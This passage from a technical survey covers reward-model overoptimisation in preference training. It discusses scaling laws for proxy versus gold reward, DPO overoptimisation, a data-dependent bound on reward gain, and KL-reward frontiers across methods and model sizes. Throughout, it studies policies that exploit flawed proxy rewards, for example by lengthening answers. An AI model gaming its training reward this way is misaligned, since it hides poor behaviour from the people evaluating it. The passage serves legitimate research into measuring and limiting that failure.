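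This tests the formula only indirectly. The predicted gain comes from changing the reward model before the policy has gone too far, but every round ran for a fixed number of steps, long enough to pass the peak. The experiment supports the idea that fresh reward models reduce overoptimisation, but the gains levelled off sooner than expected from log k. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the reward model within a single run. On a summarisation task, its method matched ordinary PPO until the first retraining, at 100,000 samples, and then improved significantly while PPO stagnated.

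### Direct methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and similar methods overoptimise even though they have no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs and seven values of λ. In place of gold reward, they used the models' win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

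The three methods tested differ in how far they push apart the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO penalises any departure from a fixed gap, and SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small λ, which allows a large KL, often reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The model with 1 billion parameters moved farthest from the initial policy and overoptimised almost at once. IPO reached a lower KL than the other methods at the same λ, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation.

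Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results therefore support using the square root of KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show that the logarithm is the right way to describe the bend. Neither curve can hold far beyond the data, because both eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for a win rate.

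Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against an estimate of the KL in the opposite direction, D(π0||π), and saw the same rise and fall. They estimated it from the probabilities of the preferred summaries, which resemble samples from the initial policy because supervised fine-tuning had taught that policy to imitate them.

The paper's explanation is that preference pairs cover only a tiny share of possible answers and don't constrain the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The loss is equally low whether A and B share all the probability or almost none, so training could move nearly all of it to C, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated environment, all three methods did put substantial probability on sequences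 outside the training data.

Training statistics did little to predict overoptimisation. Within each model size, a policy's win rate had no visible relation to how accurately its log-ratios ranked the preference pairs.

Answer length was one feature the policies exploited. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a model's answer predicted its log-ratio against the initial policy. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and, at every model size, when the KL was low. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the initial policy, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad. Some correlation is expected because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, but this doesn't obviously explain why it was strongest at low KL. If their reading is right, stopping training early doesn't protect against length bias.

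Correcting for length during training didn't remove overoptimisation. It changed how win rate varied with KL, and may have made the later decline worse. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

### Accuracy and the amount of data

A team choosing a reward model usually knows its accuracy on held-out comparisons but not its α and β. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to overoptimisation, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this.

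More recent results count against accuracy as a general guide to how well a proxy will train a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language-model judges that write out which of two stories they prefer. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and the proxies were smaller judges trained on its verdicts. Proxies that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than proxies that gave only a verdict. But when used as the training signal for an online form of DPO, the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

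The gold model also output verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies whose judges resembled it. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge to compare answers from two of the matched settings, the verdict-only setting won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Any study with a gold model could have this bias. Raychev and colleagues also did not fit a curve of reward against KL, because their stored KL values had already been smoothed.

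Gao and colleagues (2022) found that more preference comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, though with fewer than about 2,000 their reward models were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. The coefficients α and β didn't follow a clean pattern as the data grew, so the paper has no formula for how many comparisons a given KL requires.

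### A law for data and KL together

Aouad and colleagues supplied such a formula in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of KL and log M).

When KL is the smaller quantity, moving the policy farther can bring more reward. Once KL passes log M, only more data can help.

They derive this from a simplified model of preference training. There is a large pool of possible answers, and their gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The M comparisons involve pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and the initial policy doesn't know the rewards either. Any policy that uses the comparisons then satisfies

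gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM)).

The KL part is the σ√(2KL) ceiling from the previous section. For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contains no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside the data gains nothing on average. At most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt on average, and the most the policy can do is pick the best of them.

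Let Z be the amount by which that best answer exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. The exponential of the largest reward is never more than the sum of the exponentials of all of them, so for every positive t

average of exp(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as the bound that leads to the KL ceiling, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of KL. Choosing the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

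The next table applies the bound with σ = 1 and an invented p of 0.01.

| Comparisons, M | log(1 + 2pM) | Largest gain at any KL | Largest gain at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.56 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 6,000 | 4.80 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 60,000 | 7.09 | 3.77 | 3.16 |
| 600,000 | 9.39 | 4.33 | 3.16 |

Each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 more nats of KL and brings a smaller gain than the one before. For a policy limited to 5 nats, using more than about 7,000 comparisons doesn't raise the limit.

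Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the bound. Their construction ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, it ranks 774 answers. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer from a random group of suitable ones, and the size of the group determines the policy's KL. For large M and KL, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. The same scaling holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

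The theory explains why reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected reward given the data, so an answer that appears in no comparison gets the average. Optimising such a proxy too hard brings no gain but does no harm. Real reward models extrapolate, and may give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in their training data. The downward half of Gao and colleagues' curves comes from errors that the theory leaves out.

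To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 training prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, then fitted a straight line to these peaks against √(log M). They repeated this with exponential tilting instead of best-of-n, and with noisy labels that reversed about a third of the preferences.

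The quality of a fit is the share of the variation in peak reward that it explains. For fits using √(log M), this share was between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method. The next table shows four of these combinations, all with the smallest proxy.

| Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
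| Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It separates √(log M) from log M much less well because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) deviates from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. With exact labels and the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin, but log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. A much wider range of M would be a better test.

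The fits also test only the shape of the relation, not the predicted size of the gain, because each line has a free slope and starting point. The data grew by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, gold rewards weren't normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The law still fits, which suggests it doesn't depend closely on the assumption of normality.

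Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and trained no policies, and they name both as the next things to test. The lack of trained policies matters most for anyone who wants to use log M as a limit on KL. With 300,000 comparisons, that limit would be only about 13 nats, even if every answer suited every prompt. Wolf and colleagues' policies collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, although their first reward model was trained on just 1,000 instructions. Much of the KL in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect reward, so a limit derived for efficient selection would stop a reinforcement learning run far too early.

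## Comparing training runs on the KL-reward frontier

The KL-reward frontier is the highest average reward that policies reach at each value of KL from the initial policy. Researchers use it to compare training methods because one run may end with a higher reward only by moving farther from the initial policy. On this view, a method is better if its policies earn more reward at the same KL.

### The best possible frontier

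When the reward is known, exponential tilting gives the best possible frontier. By the exact solution of the training objective, any policy π falls short of the best value of reward minus λ times KL by λ D(π||q), where q is the tilted policy for that λ. If π and q have the same KL, they pay the same penalty, so the whole shortfall is in reward:

reward of q − reward of π = λ D(π||q).

The right-hand side is never negative, so no policy with the same KL can have a higher reward than q. A policy with a smaller KL has a smaller penalty, so its reward must be lower than q's. Reducing λ from a very large value towards zero traces out the whole frontier.

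With many prompts, the limit applies to the average KL, and the best policy uses the same λ for every prompt while the KL varies. λ is the reward gained from one more nat, so if it differed between two prompts, shifting some KL from one to the other could raise the average reward. When a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its KL is σ²/(2λ²), so a prompt with twice the standard deviation should get four times the KL.

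The best frontier also never curves upwards when plotted against KL. If a system chooses between two policies at random, using one for two thirds of its answers and the other for the rest, its average reward is the weighted average of the two policies' rewards, and its KL is at most the weighted average of their KLs. By varying the split, the system can reach any reward on the straight line between the two policies at the corresponding KL or less.

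For a real language model, the tilted policy can't be computed in practice because the constant Z is a sum over every possible answer. Most studies therefore compare methods with each other, without knowing how far any of them is from the optimum.

### Building a frontier from training runs

1. Train several policies with each method, varying λ or the target KL, and repeat each setting with different random seeds.
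2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Have every checkpoint answer prompts that were not used in training, then measure its average reward and its KL from the same initial policy.
4. Plot reward against KL or its square root, d, and find the highest reward each method reached at each KL.

"Seeds" can refer to repeated training runs or to repeated sampling from the same trained model. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) tested six values of λ from 0.025 to 1 on a film-review task and averaged the results over ten generations from the trained models. Generating more answers reduces sampling noise, but measuring how much the model varies between training runs requires training it again with the same settings.

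The following invented runs show how to read the result.

| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, early | 5 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| Run A, final | 20 | 4.47 | 1.6 |
| Run B, final | 10 | 3.16 | 1.5 |

Run A ends with the higher reward, but it also moved farther. Because reward tends to rise linearly with d, interpolating in d gives the fairest estimate of A's reward at 10 nats. At that KL, d is 3.16, which is 41% of the way from 2.24 to 4.47, so A's reward is about 1.25. B is ahead by about 0.25 at equal KL. By the same interpolation, A would need about 17 nats to reach B's reward of 1.5.

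The estimate of 1.25 depends on the line being straight. Mixing A's two checkpoints guarantees a reward of at least 1.2 at no more than 10 nats, but A's actual policy at 10 nats could be better or worse than either figure. Saving a checkpoint at 10 nats would allow its reward to be measured directly. The gap of 0.25 could also partly reflect random variation between seeds. If each reward had a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, the gap would be only about twice its own standard deviation.

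### DPO and PPO on film reviews

Rafailov and colleagues used such a frontier in 2023 as evidence for DPO. They trained a GPT-2 Large model, already fine-tuned on film reviews, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and labelled the preference pairs. The sweep had 22 runs, including DPO with λ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. They evaluated each policy on test prompts after every 100 training steps.

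DPO reached the highest reward at every KL, beating even PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. This comparison is the most informative because the two methods have the same objective and PPO had no reward-model errors to exploit, so PPO's lower frontier must come from how well it optimised the objective. The team tried two implementations of this version of PPO and tuned one of them further, but better settings might still have narrowed the gap.

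*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that two variants of DPO, which control KL token by token, achieved higher reward than DPO at a given KL on the same task. No method can rise above the tilted frontier, so DPO's frontier must also have been below it.

The film-review result doesn't show which method is better in general. The experiment used a small model and a reward that was correct by definition, so it couldn't test how either method performs when the reward is a flawed proxy.

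### Two algorithms that looked the same

Two methods can also have frontiers too similar to show which is better. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares PPO with KLQ, an algorithm that learns to predict the eventual reward of each possible next token and derives the policy from those predictions. The study trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. On held-out prompts the two frontiers were very similar, and most of the differences appeared to be noise. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, so the researchers could do few repeats.

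GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, nevertheless preferred KLQ's answers at every λ on both tasks. The paper suggests that KLQ may generalise better. But the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, and it reused the same prompts for every λ. A few prompts that happened to suit KLQ would have helped it each time, so the agreement across λ is weaker evidence than it would be with new prompts for each value. The judge's preferences may also reflect differences that the reward model missed.

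### Online and offline training

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used KL to compare two ways of learning from the same preferences. Offline training uses a fixed set of answer pairs. In online training, the current policy writes new pairs, and a proxy preference model trained on the fixed set chooses the better answer in each. Both versions used the IPO loss, so they differed only in where the pairs came from.

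As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model supplied the preferences, in this case by relabelling four datasets. The gold model had 11 billion parameters, and the policies and proxy models had 770 million. The gold model then compared each policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, which had the advantage of being trained online against the gold model itself.

On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The gap between the peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

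Tang and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the gap, including that online training sees a wider variety of answers. They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Using them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, but came much closer to the online result on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from training on answers close to what the policy currently writes. Pairs written by the finished online policies also helped very little, even though they were of higher quality than the original data.

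The offline policies picked the preferred answer in the original pairs with an accuracy of 60–70%, higher than the online policies, but they wrote worse answers. Ranking the methods by this accuracy alone would have wrongly put the offline ones first.

The experiment used only prompts from the training data, so it doesn't show how the policies would compare on new ones. Each KL estimate came from one answer to each of 256 prompts, so every point has some horizontal error.

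### Best-of-n as a near-optimal frontier

Best-of-n often comes very close to the best possible frontier. Beirami and colleagues measured reward by win rate against the initial policy and found that the curves for best-of-n and exponential tilting were almost the same in two worked examples. Another method, rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers until one reaches a chosen reward, did worse at equal KL.

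The next table gives the win rates when each answer is very unlikely, so that repeats and ties don't matter. Each row compares the three methods at the same KL.

| n | KL (nats) | Tilting | Best-of-n | Rewind-and-repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% |

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, explain the connection. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹, by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u, can be rewritten as

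n exp( (n − 1) log u ),

which is an exponential tilt with log u as the reward and λ = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal for the logarithm of the rank, and n sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd is worth as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to mislead with a flawed reward model.

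Their method, BOND, trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that it needs to write only one answer per prompt. BOND can do this in stages. Taking the best of two answers from a policy that already behaves like best-of-two is the same as taking the best of four from the initial policy, so ten best-of-two stages correspond to n = 1,024. Sessa and colleagues report that a version of BOND gave Google's Gemma models more reward at a given KL than standard reinforcement learning did. Training therefore doesn't have to use KL as inefficiently as PPO did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

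Best-of-n can be far from optimal when rewards are very uneven, because it uses only their order. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Initial policy | Best-of-4 | Tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.016 | 75% | 32% | 47% |
| Middling | 0.164 | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Good | 0.820 | 5% | 19% | 34% |

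The initial policy's average reward is 0.09. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.24 at a KL of 0.42 nats, while tilting reaches 0.32 at the same KL. Much of best-of-4's KL comes from shifting probability to the middling answer, which ranks above the poor one but has only a slightly higher reward. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the frontier only at around n = 50.

### Smoothing the choice

Soft best-of-n fixes this problem by using the size of the rewards. It chooses each of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the initial policy. As n grows with λ fixed, the method approaches the tilted policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL of the tilted policy from the soft best-of-n policy is at most

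(1/n) × sinh²(1/(2λ)),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With n = 100, the limit is 0.014 nats at λ = 0.5 and 0.13 at λ = 0.25. A smaller λ needs more samples because the tilted policy then concentrates on answers that a small sample may not contain.

Smoothing can also help when the proxy reward is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2026) examines this with theory and experiments. It bounds how far each method's true reward can fall below the best achievable. For ordinary best-of-n, the bound depends on the proxy's largest error on any answer, since a single badly overrated answer will win whenever it appears in the sample. For the soft version, the bound depends on a weighted average of the squared errors, which is smaller. But smoothing sometimes passes over the best answer, so ordinary best-of-n has the better bound if the proxy has no errors.

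These are upper limits on the loss, so a method with a smaller limit may not do better in practice. In the experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, answers got worse at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* therefore gives some reason to try smoothing when a team doubts its reward model, but the right λ depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which the team usually doesn't know.

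### Whether KL can compare different methods

Gao and colleagues warned against comparing methods by KL because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Best-of-n only selects among answers from the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step, so the policy can keep moving away from the initial one. Tang and colleagues nevertheless treat KL as a common budget and describe it as a calibrated way to compare algorithms.

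The two papers use KL to answer different questions. Measuring optimisation by KL assumes that two policies at the same KL have been optimised about equally hard against the proxy, and the evidence is clearly against this. At 10 nats, best-of-n picks the best of about 60,000 answers, while a reinforcement learning run may still be at an early stage.

Using KL as a budget assumes only that moving away from the initial policy is undesirable, and that every nat is equally undesirable whatever change in behaviour produces it. Gao and colleagues use KL this way when they call reinforcement learning less "KL-efficient". The second assumption is weak because a policy that opens every answer with a harmless stock phrase can add several nats of KL, while another policy could change its behaviour in an important way with much less. A budget comparison would favour the second policy.

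This objection does little to weaken Tang and colleagues' main finding. Their two methods have the same loss and start from the same model, so they are more alike than PPO and best-of-n. The online policies also had the higher peak win rate, which is an advantage regardless of their KL. However, the comparison leaves out compute, and online training uses more of it because it needs a preference model and must keep generating answers.

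### How a frontier can mislead

A frontier with proxy reward on the vertical axis can show an improvement that isn't real. Gao and colleagues trained policies with several values of λ and plotted both rewards. At a given KL, a larger KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which depended only on the KL reached, so the gap between the two grew. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The 2026 comparison of reference resets with penalty schedules found differences in gold reward at a given KL, so how a team applies the penalty can sometimes matter.

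Replacing the proxy with a judge doesn't remove the problem, because changing the judge's instructions can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the DPO paper's summarisation experiment, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 47% of comparisons when the instructions asked only for the better summary, and in 54% when they also asked which summary was more concise. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of comparisons.

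Answer length affects both axes. Sequence KL adds up over tokens, so longer answers move a method to the right on the chart even if its per-token KL is no higher than its rival's. Longer answers also move it upwards if the judge favours them, as GPT-4 did when given the simpler instructions. Reporting average length and per-token KL next to the frontier lets readers see these effects.

In runs with a strong penalty, KL can rise and then fall, so one run can have two different rewards at the same KL. Suppose a policy first reaches 12 nats with a reward of 1.2 and later returns to 12 nats with a reward of 1.5. A frontier that keeps only the best checkpoints would show 1.5. If that point were compared with a checkpoint from another method's first pass through 12 nats, longer training would look like a better algorithm. Labeling each point with its training step avoids this mistake.

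Two methods may also cover different ranges of KL. In the invented comparison, B stopped at 10 nats, so its reward at 20 is unknown. Extending A's line to 40 nats would predict a reward of about 2.1, but gold reward may have peaked well before that. Comparisons between best-of-n and reinforcement learning often have this problem because best-of-n rarely goes beyond 10 nats. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the learning rate, penalty strength and length of their offline runs, which spread the resulting policies over a wider range of KL.

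Unequal tuning is harder to detect from the chart. A frontier keeps only the best results, so a method with more attempts has more chances of a high reward by luck. If ten settings were equally good and their measured rewards varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the ten would appear about 0.15 better than it was. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting their rewards on another removes the part of this error that comes from the choice of prompts.

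Tang and colleagues pooled many settings for offline training but used only one for online training. This should have favoured the offline method, so the online advantage is more convincing than it would have been with an equal sweep. However, the online setting came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task. In the comparison of KLQ with PPO, both algorithms used default settings that earlier developers had optimised for PPO, so KLQ might have come out ahead with tuning of its own.

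## Whether equal KL means equal training across model sizes

A KL-reward frontier compares methods that start from the same initial policy. Models of different sizes have different initial policies, so a KL divergence of 10 nats may not represent the same amount of preference training for a model with 1 billion parameters as for one with 50 billion. Researchers who study how model size changes the effects of preference training need a measure that means the same at every size, or they can mistake an effect of more training for an effect of size.

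### A gender-bias result with two explanations

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their models for gender bias. They had each model complete sentences such as "For work, the lady is a ...", using 12 pairs of gendered words, and recorded the probabilities of 76 occupations. For each occupation, they divided the probability after the female word by the probability after the male word, took the logarithm, and averaged over the pairs. A model's bias score is the average absolute value of these results across occupations.

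The preference-trained models had higher bias scores than their initial policies, and the scores appeared to grow with model size. Bai and colleagues expected this trend to reflect unequal training rather than size, because the larger models had more stable runs and so trained for longer. Preference training can raise the bias score because it makes a model's choices less random, much as a lower sampling temperature does, and the log-ratios in the score grow roughly in proportion to 1/temperature. If a model is twice as likely to name an occupation after one word as after the other, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 makes it about 3.2 times as likely. The trained models behaved very much like the initial policies at a temperature of about 0.6.

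The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare model sizes after equal training, and its appendix doesn't give the KL each model reached. Using the same number of training samples would not have been enough, since models of different sizes can move away from their initial policies at different rates. A direct test would save checkpoints of every size at, say, 5, 10 and 20 nats, and compare their bias at each KL. If bias still grew with size, longer training would be a much weaker explanation.

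### Parallel lines from seven policies

The best evidence that KL is comparable across sizes comes from Bai and colleagues, who trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the same reward model. They found roughly parallel lines of reward against d. Each additional unit of d raised the reward by about the same amount at every size, though the lines could start at different rewards.

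Bai and colleagues conjectured that, if the lines really are parallel, researchers could use a small model's training run to forecast the result for a large one. They reported no test of this. Suppose a small policy's reward rises from −1 to 1 over 64 nats. Then d = √64 = 8, and the slope is 0.25 per unit of d. If a large model scores 0.5 before training, a parallel line predicts a reward of 2.5 after 64 nats. The forecast still requires an estimate of how far the large model will move, which the small run doesn't provide.

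Two features of the experiment may have helped make the lines parallel. The initial policies of all sizes had learned to imitate the next-token predictions of the same 52-billion-parameter model, which had a prompt describing a helpful assistant, so they were probably more alike than models of different sizes usually are. The team also limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for differences in length.

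The evidence is weakest for the small models. Some of their runs became unstable and ended early. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the reward models having been trained on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, which differ from the small models' text. A reward of 1 may therefore not indicate the same quality at 13 million parameters as at 52 billion, even when the same reward model assigns both scores.

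### Two policies with almost the same peak

Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against two proxy reward models, one with 12 million parameters and one with 3 billion. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, although the researchers had thought the larger one might overoptimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

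This result supports KL as a common scale across model sizes. The peak marks the point where further training starts to do harm, and the two policies reached it at about the same KL. The larger policy needed more steps to get there because its KL grew more slowly.

The larger policy also gained less gold reward between its start and its peak. Since the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, the larger policy must have gained less proxy reward too. This conflicts with the parallel lines, which imply equal gains at equal d. The initial policies might explain the difference, because Gao and colleagues trained theirs on human demonstrations instead of having both imitate one model. Lines that are "roughly parallel" across a 4,000-fold range of sizes could also differ in slope between neighbouring sizes.

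Gao and colleagues offer a possible reason for the shared peak, based on the Bayesian reading of preference training. A larger initial policy may simply be a more accurate prior, or a better model of human demonstrations. The reward model supplies the evidence, and it has the same flaws whichever policy is trained against it. Lambert mentions a different idea, that larger policies have more room to raise reward while keeping KL small. This experiment doesn't support it, because the larger policy had less KL per step but also gained less reward.

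### Different starting points

Matching KL across model sizes is open to objection because each value measures the departure from a different model. Measuring every size from one common model would remove this difference, but KL would then be above zero before training began, and it would mix the effect of size with the effect of training. Each model's own initial policy is the more useful reference for a study of what training changes. The study should also test the initial policies and report how far each model's behaviour has changed.

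A harder problem is that a larger model may already behave as its trainers want. Suppose three models of different sizes choose between a good answer and a bad one, and the larger models choose the good answer more often before training.

| Initial share of good answers | Share after moving 0.223 nats | Change | KL needed to reach 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | +30 points | 0.89 nats |
| 50% | 82% | +32 points | 0.22 nats |
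| 80% | 100% | +20 points | 0.001 nats |

At the same KL, the first model still gives both good and bad answers, while the last model gives no bad ones. Training the models to the same final behaviour would instead give the first model hundreds of times as much KL as the last.

To check whether unequal training explains a difference between model sizes, researchers can plot the behaviour they study against both KL and absolute reward, using one reward model for all sizes. The first plot compares models that have moved equally far from their initial policies, and the second compares models that score equally well. For example, if gender bias grew with size in both plots, unequal training would be an unlikely cause. If it grew with size only at equal KL, the larger models might be more biased because they had reached higher rewards, and a smaller model trained to the same reward might be just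 as biased.

Absolute reward is also an imperfect way to compare training across model sizes. The reward model's scores may be less reliable for small models' answers, as Bai and colleagues suspected, and a policy can reach a given reward by exploiting the reward model without giving better answers. So agreement between the two plots is stronger evidence than either plot alone.

### Differences in length and spread

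Models of different sizes may also write answers of different lengths, which affects sequence KL. If one model's answers are half as long as another's, it needs twice the average KL per token to reach the same sequence KL.

Per-token KL removes the effect of response length. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) used it as a common scale for models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, though it studied later fine-tuning, not preference training itself. Per-token KL can mislead when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. If training changes only whether a model opens with a refusal, and this contributes 5 nats, per-token KL is 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.025 for a 200-token one, even though the decision to refuse has changed by the same amount. Reporting both sequence and per-token KL, or limiting all models to the same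 short length, makes this problem easier to detect.

The largest possible gain at a given KL also depends on the spread of rewards under the initial policy. Aouad and colleagues use a bound of σ√(2KL), where σ describes that spread. If σ is 1 for a small model and 0.8 for a large one, their largest possible gains at 20 nats are 6.3 and 5.1. A larger model whose answers are more uniform in quality could therefore gain less at equal KL even if training worked equally well. This might explain the smaller gain of the 6-billion-parameter policy, though Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Dividing each model's gain by the spread of its initial rewards would adjust for the difference.

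Some indirect evidence suggests that this spread matters in practice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that the variance of the reward over the initial policy's answers correlated strongly with how much reward rose in the first pass through the training data. However, that experiment compared reward models for a fixed initial policy, not policies of different sizes.

Finally, models can differ in how evenly they spread probability over their answers, and this directly affects the gender-bias case. Suppose that training only lowers a model's effective temperature to 0.6. This produces a KL of 0.008 nats on a choice that the initial policy splits 60/40, and 0.043 nats, about five times as much, on a 90/10 choice. The log-ratio between the two options grows by the same factor in both cases. If larger models start out more confident, matching KL would sharpen them less than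 smaller models, and could hide a real effect of size on bias. Bai and colleagues' comparison of a trained model with its own initial policy at a lower temperature is a useful check, because any bias beyond that of the initial policy at the matching temperature must come from something other than sharpening.

### Evidence from more sizes

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes may be too few to reveal a trend. Wolf and colleagues nonetheless cite the result to justify using a single small policy, about a third the size of the smaller one Gao and colleagues tested. Bai and colleagues used seven policies that cover a much wider range of sizes, but their results support a claim about the slope of the reward curve, not about where gold reward peaks.

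No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained models of several sizes to matched KL and then compared their behaviour. Raychev and colleagues came closest, training policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with online DPO, with 4-billion-parameter judges choosing between answers. Larger policies reached higher gold ratings when the judge gave only verdicts. With a judge that reasoned first, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the largest at about step 130.

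This order is the opposite of what one would expect from Gao and colleagues' results. If larger policies moved more slowly in KL and peaked at the same KL as smaller ones, they would peak later. In these runs, the largest policy must either have moved faster or peaked at a lower KL. Raychev and colleagues' plots of gold ratings against KL can't be used to tell which, because the stored KL values are unreliable. Each curve also comes from a single training run, so part of the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

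Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, found different outcomes at similar KL across model sizes. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. KL grew steadily in the smallest and largest policies without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter policy showed severe overoptimisation at similar KL values. They conclude that the KL a policy can safely use is "inherently model-dependent".

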